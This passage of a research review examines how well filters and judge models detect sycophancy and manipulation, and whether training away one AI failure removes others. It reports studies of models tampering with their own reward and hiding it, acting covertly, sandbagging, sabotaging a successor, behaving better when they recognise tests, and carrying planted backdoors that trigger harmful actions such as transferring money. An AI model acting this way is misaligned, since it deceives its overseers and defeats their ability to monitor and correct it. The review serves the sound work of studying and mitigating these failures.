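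A filter may also need to see earlier turns to catch a failure. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that monitors live conversations for five "dark patterns", or manipulative design techniques. One of these is sneaking, which means bringing in a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally. The classifier evaluated one exchange at a time, and the two researchers who checked the conversations also saw only the user's latest message and the reply, so neither the classifier nor the researchers could check whether the user had raised a topic earlier. Both researchers confirmed all 12 harmful suggestions in their sample, but of the eight cases of sneaking, one researcher confirmed five and the other seven.

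The harm also depends on the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the slanted advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the choices to move apart. The chatbot still supplied facts and counterarguments, and people may have allowed for its bias. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought choices together less, but did not leave them further apart than they were with no chat.

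A filter that blocked these slanted answers would therefore have removed advice that did some good. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. These results show that measuring how slanted answers are does not measure how harmful they are. But the conversations lasted at most four minutes and were mostly about economic decisions, so the results may not apply to a distressed person who talks to a chatbot every night.

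Research on manipulation shows the same gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and the effects differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. A filter that counts cues might therefore block many answers that influence nobody and miss the few that do.

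### How well judge models recognise flattery and manipulation

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six dark patterns, using 660 prompts. Judge models found the tested pattern in 48% of conversations on average, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking, which here means changing the meaning of a text the user wants rephrased. The tested models are now old, but the comparison between judges and people is still useful. Three people labelled 1,680 examples, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare their labels with those of three judge models. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

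| Behaviour | Kappa between judge and people, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.90–0.98 |
| Claiming human traits | 0.64–0.75 |
| Fostering friendship to retain users | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sycophancy | 0.27–0.73 |
| Sneaking | 0.42–0.56 |
| Favouring the developer's brand | 0.44–0.49 |

Simple agreement percentages hide this difference. For sycophancy, the judges agreed with people on 89–95% of examples, but sycophancy was rare in these tests, so a judge that never reported it would also have agreed with people most of the time. On positive cases, agreement ranged from 35% to 87%.

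Newer judges can do better, though often on an easier task. The judge in *SyPS* (2026) agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73, but only after the researchers had excluded answers that the annotators could not classify, which a working filter would also have to handle. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, kappa exceeded 0.75, but the judge only had to classify each answer's stance, and the researchers inferred sycophancy by comparing stances. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories of a user, used a judge to assess sycophancy directly. That judge agreed with people on 78% of 50 samples, with a kappa of 0.54.

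Judge models also disagree with one another. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, the two main judges disagreed on 23.2% of single-turn cases. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges disagreed on 530 answers from AI tutors, and researchers who reviewed these by hand labelled 520 of them sycophantic. The researchers also reviewed 100 cases where the judges had agreed and found ten sycophantic answers that both had passed. The difficult answers tended to mix a correction with reassurance, hedging and partial concessions. In this test, a filter that acted whenever either judge objected would have been right about nearly all the split cases. It would probably be right less often in ordinary traffic, where sycophancy is rarer.

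Better judge models won't solve the problem if people disagree about the correct label. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 6 of 17 (35%). Their scores were often close, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, and a judge model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.57. Three researchers who labelled 24 pieces of AI-assisted writing for *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) often noticed sycophancy but disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much. In the pilot by Li and colleagues, the annotators agreed least about whether the user had expressed a belief, preference or self-image, with an alpha of 0.46.

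These samples are small, but *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) supports the same conclusion with 200 records of AI agents navigating a simulated New York. Three judge models agreed fairly well on how efficiently an agent pursued its goal, but much less on how susceptible it was to manipulation. Harmful influence in the simulation could look like ordinary directions.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are manipulative, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless answers. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

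If p is the share of answers that are bad, c the share of bad answers that the filter catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]. The table applies this formula to error rates calculated from the published results, again assuming that 1% of answers are bad.

| Detector | Bad answers caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
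| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Each human coder in *AI Watchdog* | 88% | 2% | 31% |
| The classifier in *AI Watchdog*, in use | 87% | 25% | 3% |
| The sycophancy judge in *PersistBench* | 81% | 26% | 3% |

The *AI Watchdog* figures are calculated as if the chatbot always followed the experiment's script, but it sometimes strayed. The *PersistBench* figures come from only 50 samples. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but they would have to fall a long way. If a filter for manipulation had a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, like the refusal rate of the Constitutional Classifiers, and still caught 90% of cases, about 95% of its flags would be right. The human coders in *AI Watchdog* flagged 2% of the neutral turns, 40 times that rate.

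A filter with many false alarms can still be useful if it only does something mild, such as showing a warning. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to use dark patterns in 10 of its 28 turns. In one of those turns, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without a warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw a warning they could dismiss. Across all the scripted patterns, the warnings reduced the share of suggestions people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%.

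Each group had only 30 people. About four warnings per person were false alarms, but the study measured only decisions that followed a scripted dark pattern, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions. A one-sided test of steering has the same weakness.

User reports are unlikely to make up for a weak filter. Everyone in the experiment could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative turn. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns and followed 77% of the suggestions in them.

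### Detecting a pattern in a sample

A developer who can't identify the bad answers may still be able to tell that a new version of the model produces more of them. Suppose the old version agrees with users in 50% of test conversations and the new one in 55%. No single answer reveals the change, because both versions agree about half the time. To detect it, the developer needs roughly this many independent answers from each version:

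n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Detecting a change half as large, 2.5 points, requires roughly four times the sample, or about 6,260 answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many in moments.

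A judge that is far too unreliable to block individual answers can still be good enough to compare two versions of a model. If the judge in *PersistBench* scored both versions, it would catch 81% of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flag 26% of the others. If the true rate of sycophantic answers rose from 50% to 55%, the measured rate would rise from about 53.5% to 56.2%. To detect that smaller rise, the developer would need about 5,300 answers per version instead of 1,560, but these are still easy to collect.

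This comparison works only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. If the new version hedges more and the judge tends to miss hedged flattery, the measured rate of flattery could fall while the true rate rises. Absolute rates are less trustworthy than comparisons. In *DarkBench*, the main results put the average rate of dark patterns at 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another set of judge annotations put them at 45% and 16%, about 15 points lower for each model, so the gap between the models hardly changed.

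### Whole conversations and aggregate monitoring

Developers can filter on whole conversations instead of single answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the whole conversation after each of its responses. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

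Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Anthropic has also extended monitoring beyond single conversations, with a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the business customer's own cloud. Such monitoring can catch users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, even though a filter that checks each answer separately would miss them.

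These systems mainly detect harmful users, though, whereas flattery and manipulation are faults of the model. The same approach could work for these faults too, and *CogManip* (2026) already scores whole dialogues for 15 manipulation strategies. But if training has taught a model that flattery is good service, the model may not report its own flattery when it assesses itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a separate classifier partly to avoid having a system monitor its own behaviour. Self-assessment also produces false alarms. If the stronger classifier would flag 1% of all conversations, it would also flag only about 44% of the conversations flagged by Claude's self-assessment. That is accurate enough for choosing conversations to review, but not for blocking them automatically.

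Monitoring aggregates can cover many behaviours at once. If a developer tracked 1,000 measures, such as agreement, answer length and the frequency of particular words, a 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms per comparison. A 0.005% level would remove nearly all of them, and the sample needed to detect the change from 50% to 55% would rise only to about 4,800 answers. Such a monitor could have caught the rise in mentions of goblins before anybody thought to test for it. It could also have caught the GPT-4o update's sycophancy if it had tracked how often the model endorsed users' plans. But it would miss a fault that changed none of the measures, and one-sided framing might not change any of them.

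A developer who detects a pattern also doesn't know which answers to block. If agreement rises from 50% to 55%, every 100 answers include about five extra agreements, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 50. Blocking all 55 would stop the model from agreeing with anyone. The filter could restore the old rate by blocking one in eleven agreements at random, but the old version would also have given about ten out of every eleven blocked answers. The developer has to correct the model instead, by restoring the old version or training the new one further.

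## Does training away one form of a failure remove its other forms?

The examples a developer chooses for further training will show only some forms of the failure. Training on them will reduce the other forms only if it changes something they all depend on.

Suppose that in every training example a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the developer rewards the model for giving the right one. The model could learn to judge each claim on its merits, to ignore anything a user suggests, or to distrust sentences that begin "I think the answer is". All three rules earn the same reward on these examples, so the examples alone don't determine which one the model learns. The rules lead to different answers when the user is right or words the suggestion differently, and none of them determines how the model will respond to a user who wants praise for a weak poem.

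### Transfer between forms of sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training against one of two forms of factual sycophancy carries over to the other. In the first form, the model drops a correct answer when the user doubts it. In the second, it accepts an error in the user's question, although it can give the correct answer.

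Their method, SMART, first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more widely where the model is less certain. It then rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer:

reward for step t = H(answer | steps up to t − 1) − H(answer | steps up to t)

H is entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more answers. Another reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

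Without any correction, Llama 2 7B answered truthfully 12.4% of the time after a user expressed doubt and 6.8% when the question contained an error. In the main experiment, SMART raised the first figure to 51.6%. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers when the test differed from the training. The middle column gives the results of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning SMART collected.

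| Difference between training and test | Supervised fine-tuning | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on doubted answers, tested on errors in questions | 26.4 | 35.2 |
| Trained on errors in questions, tested on doubted answers | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| A different dataset of errors in questions | 23.9 | 24.5 |
| The same two datasets, in the other direction | 32.6 | 37.8 |
| A new wording of the user's doubt | 29.9 | 38.9 |

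Training on errors in questions achieved about half of the possible gain on doubted answers ((31.6 − 12.4) / (51.6 − 12.4) = 49%). Training on doubted answers achieved a larger share of the possible gain on errors in questions, but the exact share is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports SMART's accuracy on errors in questions as 48.4%, but it also reports a gain of 31.6 points, which implies an accuracy of 38.4%. The share is 68% if the accuracy was 48.4% and 90% if it was 38.4%.

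Accuracy was 12.7 points lower than in the main experiment when the test used new wording. In training, the user doubted the answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the test, the user admitted to being uncertain but suggested that the answer was wrong. Some of the gap may exist because the new wording is harder for any model to resist.

Simpler training hardly transferred. A model fine-tuned to disagree with false claims in questions scored 8.2% when users doubted its answers, which is lower than the uncorrected model. It also rejected too many correct suggestions. When Llama 2 had answered wrongly and the user tentatively offered the right answer, the fine-tuned version accepted it only 35.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for SMART. The simpler training seems to have taught the model roughly to reject what users suggest, while SMART came closer to teaching it to weigh the suggestion.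 But the transfer tests used one small model from 2023, and both forms of sycophancy concern facts rather than praise or personal advice.

Consistency training also carries over to new questions. The developer trains the model to answer a question that includes the user's opinion as it would without the opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on three sets of questions and tested them on a fourth, MMLU. Models as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted wrong suggestions more often without losing accuracy, although the form of sycophancy was the same in training and testing. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports wider transfer, in which training against one bias reduced biased reasoning on eight others. The paper therefore suggests that the method might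 help with biases nobody has identified yet.

The developer still needs a version of each prompt that doesn't trigger the bias. Writing one is easy when the trigger is an added sentence such as "I like answer A". It is impossible when the model favors the first option in a list, because every list has a first option. It would also be difficult when the user is grieving, because the user's feelings are part of what the model should respond to.

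Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights using wrong suggestions and expressions of doubt from users, then deleted them. The deletion did not reliably reduce inflated feedback or social validation, but it did work against kinds of pressure over facts that had not been used to select the weights. When users supported a wrong answer with an argument, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 55.4% of the time, down from 89.7%.

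Correcting one form of a failure can even make a related form worse. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 3% of the neurons in a set of layers in two Gemma 2 models. The training examples were mostly factual questions with a false belief inserted, paired with answers that did not defer to it. They then tested whether the models would choose the answer that matched a user's stated opinion. The figures are percentages of sycophantic choices.

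| Topic | 2B model, before | 2B model, after | 9B model, before | 9B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

The paper's discussion lists political sycophancy among the improvements, but its tables show that it rose in both models. A second version of the method, which chose the neurons differently, raised it even more. The drops in the smaller model's scores are also hard to interpret, because choosing at random between two options would score 50%.

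Ordinary training can also reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing others. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three forms at each training stage of three open models. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from 78.4% to 60.5%, but raised agreement with users' opinions from 71.6% to 79.6% and social sycophancy from 52.9% to 83.9%. The other two models changed in the same directions. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because models often ramble before supervised fine-tuning, which makes them hard to test. Still, a developer who tracked only the first measure would have thought that sycophancy was falling.

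### From sycophancy to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether correcting a mild failure also corrects a serious one. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad conduct, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. The model rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

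When the researchers trained away the sycophancy, reward tampering fell substantially, although they had not trained against it directly. It was still more common than in the model that had never gone through the series. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference to tampering. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model it was in training.

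Later work has found that training a model in one form of reward hacking, where it earns its reward without doing the task properly, can increase another. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit rewards for computer code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised code exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%.

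Correcting one failure reduced some others, but not all. A correction trained on needlessly long answers reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy roughly halved the length of answers. Both faults may come from a tendency to write whatever impresses a grader. Correcting code exploits, however, required training data specific to them, even though the failure itself spread easily between sycophancy and code.

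Corrections have transferred better within coding. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised Qwen2.5-7B whenever they detected reward hacking in a simple test environment. Its hacking rate also fell on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

Developers may know only some of the ways a model can cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes how the model's developers noticed reward hacking in early experiments and trained on examples built from those cases. This improved the model's behaviour, but screening uncovered many more exploits they had not observed during training. A test limited to the known exploits would therefore have been incomplete, although the existence of the others doesn't show that the corrected model would use them.

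### Training against covert actions

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. A model is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured covert actions, which are easier to observe than scheming, and defined them as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

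They wrote five rules against scheming:

1. Take no covert actions and do not deceive strategically, whether directly or indirectly.
2. Treat any instruction or pressure to break the first rule as a violation of core policy.
3. Report violations of the first rule.
4. When unsure whether something breaks these rules, assume that it does.
5. If it is impossible to comply, refuse to act and tell a human.

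Four general principles accompanied them. The model should share its reasoning and intentions with people, bring them any doubts about core principles, follow the rules in unfamiliar situations, and accept no excuse, such as the greater good, for breaking the rules.

The researchers trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult these principles in their written reasoning before acting. The method, deliberative alignment, used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training tasks covered only one narrow kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules.

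The tests were much broader than the training tasks. Different researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, independently of those tasks. The evaluations covered sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in settings from software engineering to company work and strategic games. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

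Training and testing differ much more here than they do when the test uses a reworded doubt or new exam questions. But the principle "no covert actions" covers both sabotage and sandbagging, so these failures were specified in general terms even though the training tasks did not include them.

The correction was also incomplete. In rare cases the models still acted covertly, either without considering the principles or despite considering them. Very occasionally they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

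The improvement was smaller in a test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, which included false claims to have completed a task. Deception in this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, or by about 55%. OpenAI warns that the two reductions are not directly comparable because this test uses a different method, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

To test whether anti-scheming training also works on a model that already has a harmful goal, the researchers first trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5, its supposed successor. This made the model more likely to act covertly even in unrelated tasks. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the sabotage goal, but in further adversarial testing the researchers still found cases where the model broke the principles to pursue it. They had not taught the model to resist correction, which would have made the test harder.

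Some of the covert behaviour returned when o4-mini received further training in skills such as coding. The overall rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, but in one sandbagging test the number of cases rose from 0 to 14 in 600. The model did not cite the principles in any of those 14 cases. In many of them, it tried to work out how the test was graded and seems to have wrongly concluded that the developers wanted a low score. If so, the new failures came from trying to satisfy a grader, a motive that a rule against deception may not cover well.

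### When a model recognises the test

A model might act covertly less often because it has become more honest, or because it has become better at noticing tests. After the anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the share for o4-mini rose from 0.9% to 5.5%.

These figures alone don't show that recognising a test changed what the models did, so the researchers edited o3's written reasoning partway through a task. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Since the situation was otherwise the same, the remarks must have affected whether the model acted covertly.

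Samples where the models wrote that they were being tested can't explain the whole improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every such sample, this would account for only about 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is about 5.5 of 8.4 points. These bounds are rough because the averages may weight the tests differently, and they leave out any recognition that the models didn't write down.

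Training other than anti-scheming training can also cause test recognition. Apollo Research found that the share of samples mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate experimental run aimed purely at improving capabilities.

Newer models show similar effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against saying that it was being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of those tested. Without being told this, most had shown little sign of suspecting a test, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still behave differently when told that it is.

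Sycophancy may make models better at recognising when they are being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models to be sycophantic, and three became significantly better at recognising evaluations. Broader misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. This suggests that sycophancy does not necessarily lead to serious misbehaviour, although these tests could easily miss an increase as small as the 0.14% in Anthropic's reward-tampering experiment.

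*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Adding more test scenarios won't help a developer much in checking whether a correction has transferred to other forms of the failure if the model can recognise them all as tests, because the failure could still appear in ordinary use.

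### Sycophancy learned from neutral data

Training can also spread a failure through examples that don't show it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues traced this effect in OLMo-3-7B, whose training data is public. They asked the model 1,000 exam questions that it could answer, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

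The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. A judge model labelled 5.9% of the preferred answers as agreeing with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

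The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

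The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

ln[p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models would write y. Training towards this reward makes the student more like C and less like R in general, and the ways in which C and R differ include how they respond to pressure. In experiments with 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Training the student to imitate only the preferred answers, with nothing to contrast them with, produced less than half of the increase.

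The researchers used the model's activations to find the pairs most closely aligned with the change in behaviour, but sycophancy stayed high after they removed 60,000 of them. A random selection of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. The signal was spread so thinly through the data that no small set of examples accounted for it.

The student may have learned something broader than sycophancy. Larger teachers were usually more sycophantic, and they may also respond more to anything a user says. The test used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it can't show whether the student with a 0.6% rate would also have ignored valid corrections.

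However, most sycophancy probably doesn't begin with preference training. Across three models and three benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Even in OLMo 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used increasingly forceful objections, some with arguments and citations, so the model may already have been giving in to most of them before preference training. Blank and colleagues used shorter challenges, which left more room for an increase.

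The two studies agree that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers during preference training, for which its developers drew answers from a varied pool of models. But when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect is therefore real, but it depends on which models supply the answers. All the models trained in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently.

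Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. A developer can match teachers only on traits that somebody has thought to measure. If the teachers differed in how they framed political news, the student might learn that difference, and reading the training examples might not reveal it.

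## Is the failure gone, or does it now appear only in some contexts?

Further training can remove a failure from ordinary conversations but leave it in place when a prompt resembles the data that caused it. A developer who tests only ordinary conversations will then think the training has worked.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly through emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The main example is models fine-tuned on insecure code, which give harmful advice, praise Nazis and lie about facts.

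*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on bad data changes a model in two ways. It shifts the model's general tendencies, and it teaches tendencies that depend on features of the training examples, such as a code template. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, for example, 20% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts evoked coding. A correction may remove the general tendency but leave the one tied to code. The model then has conditional misalignment, which is absent on standard tests but returns when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

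### What a clean test can show

The standard test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each and scored them with judge models. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but the rate on other prompts could be anything.

Suppose a share q of real conversations contains some cue from the bad training data. Let a be the rate of misbehaviour with the cue and b the rate without it. Then

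overall rate = qa + (1 − q)b.

The standard test measures the failure in only some contexts. The result is zero if the failure is gone, but also if the failure now appears only in contexts the test doesn't cover.

Testing a random sample of real conversations helps only if the cue is common. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the cue and the model misbehaves in 20% of those, it misbehaves in one conversation in 50,000. A developer would need to test about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but only 14 if they knew the cue and put it in every conversation.

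### Triggers planted on purpose

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem early on with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), *Sleeper Agents* showed that some of these behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

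Nobody can train directly against an unknown trigger, but training against a known one sometimes disables others. In each experiment, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B. One such backdoor made the model transfer money when it saw an address from a certain computer network. The researchers then acted as a defender who knew nothing about the first backdoor. They planted a second one and trained the model to stop responding to it. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of experiments. After the researchers had also trained the second one away, the first worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

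The result depended on how they trained the second backdoor away. Teaching the model simply to carry on with the user's task disabled the original backdoor in 21 of 22 runs, while teaching it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. One repaired model that they examined more closely behaved normally, but its middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger, so the backdoor looks more suppressed than removed.

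*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found similar transfer in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, teaching the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone disabled neither. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived training aimed at other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal transfers when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model.

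*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor in an image classifier can respond to many triggers besides the one its maker chose, so training against one trigger leaves others that work. After such training, three kinds of backdoor still succeeded more than 95% of the time on a standard set of images.

All of these backdoors had deliberately chosen triggers. A conditional failure that arises by accident may not have a single clear trigger.

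### Mixing bad data with good

Dubiński and colleagues tested three corrections for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for models trained on insecure code. The cue was an instruction to answer inside a Python template, except in the last row, where it was a note saying that the material was for a class.

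| Correction | Model | Standard test | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with good data, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixed with good data, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Mixed with good data, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Mixed with good data, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
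| Training prompts ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

On the standard test, which doesn't include the cue, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers even when only a tenth of the data was ordinary, helpful conversations and the rest was insecure code. When the cue was present, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%.

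The average also hides large differences between questions. When the researchers offered the model one wish, it gave misaligned answers most often at an intermediate share of insecure code. They trained extra models to check that this wasn't noise. A developer therefore can't assume that reducing the bad data will reduce misbehaviour on every question.

The cue can also be an everyday subject, rather than an unusual way of asking for advice such as a code template. In another experiment, the researchers built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they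 were bored on a fishing trip, as were 4.3% when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

These rates are lower than in the coding experiment, but a prompt is much more likely to contain the cue by accident. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to test questions about fishing. Dilution also happens when nobody intends it as a correction, because the bad examples in a large training set are nearly always mixed with good ones.

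### Training on good data afterwards

Further training on good examples was far more effective. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue. That is still ten times its rate without the cue, and the original model gave none. But the training removed nearly all of the visible misbehaviour in both contexts, so it did more than hide the failure.

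In one model the researchers examined, the remaining cases came from two of the eight questions, so a different set of questions might have given a noticeably higher or lower average. The experiment also doesn't show how easily the failure would return with more training. He and colleagues tested this by retraining their corrected models on insecure code.

Fine-tuning on good examples can also cause conditional failures. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned only on behaviour that was appropriate in its context, but carried that behaviour into situations where it was wrong. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards, and those to questions about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Checking each training example separately would not have revealed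 the problem.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, as Anthropic explains, keeps the bad examples in the training data but adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The developer leaves this request out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* gives a simple example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the developer states in the training prompt that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers English questions in English.

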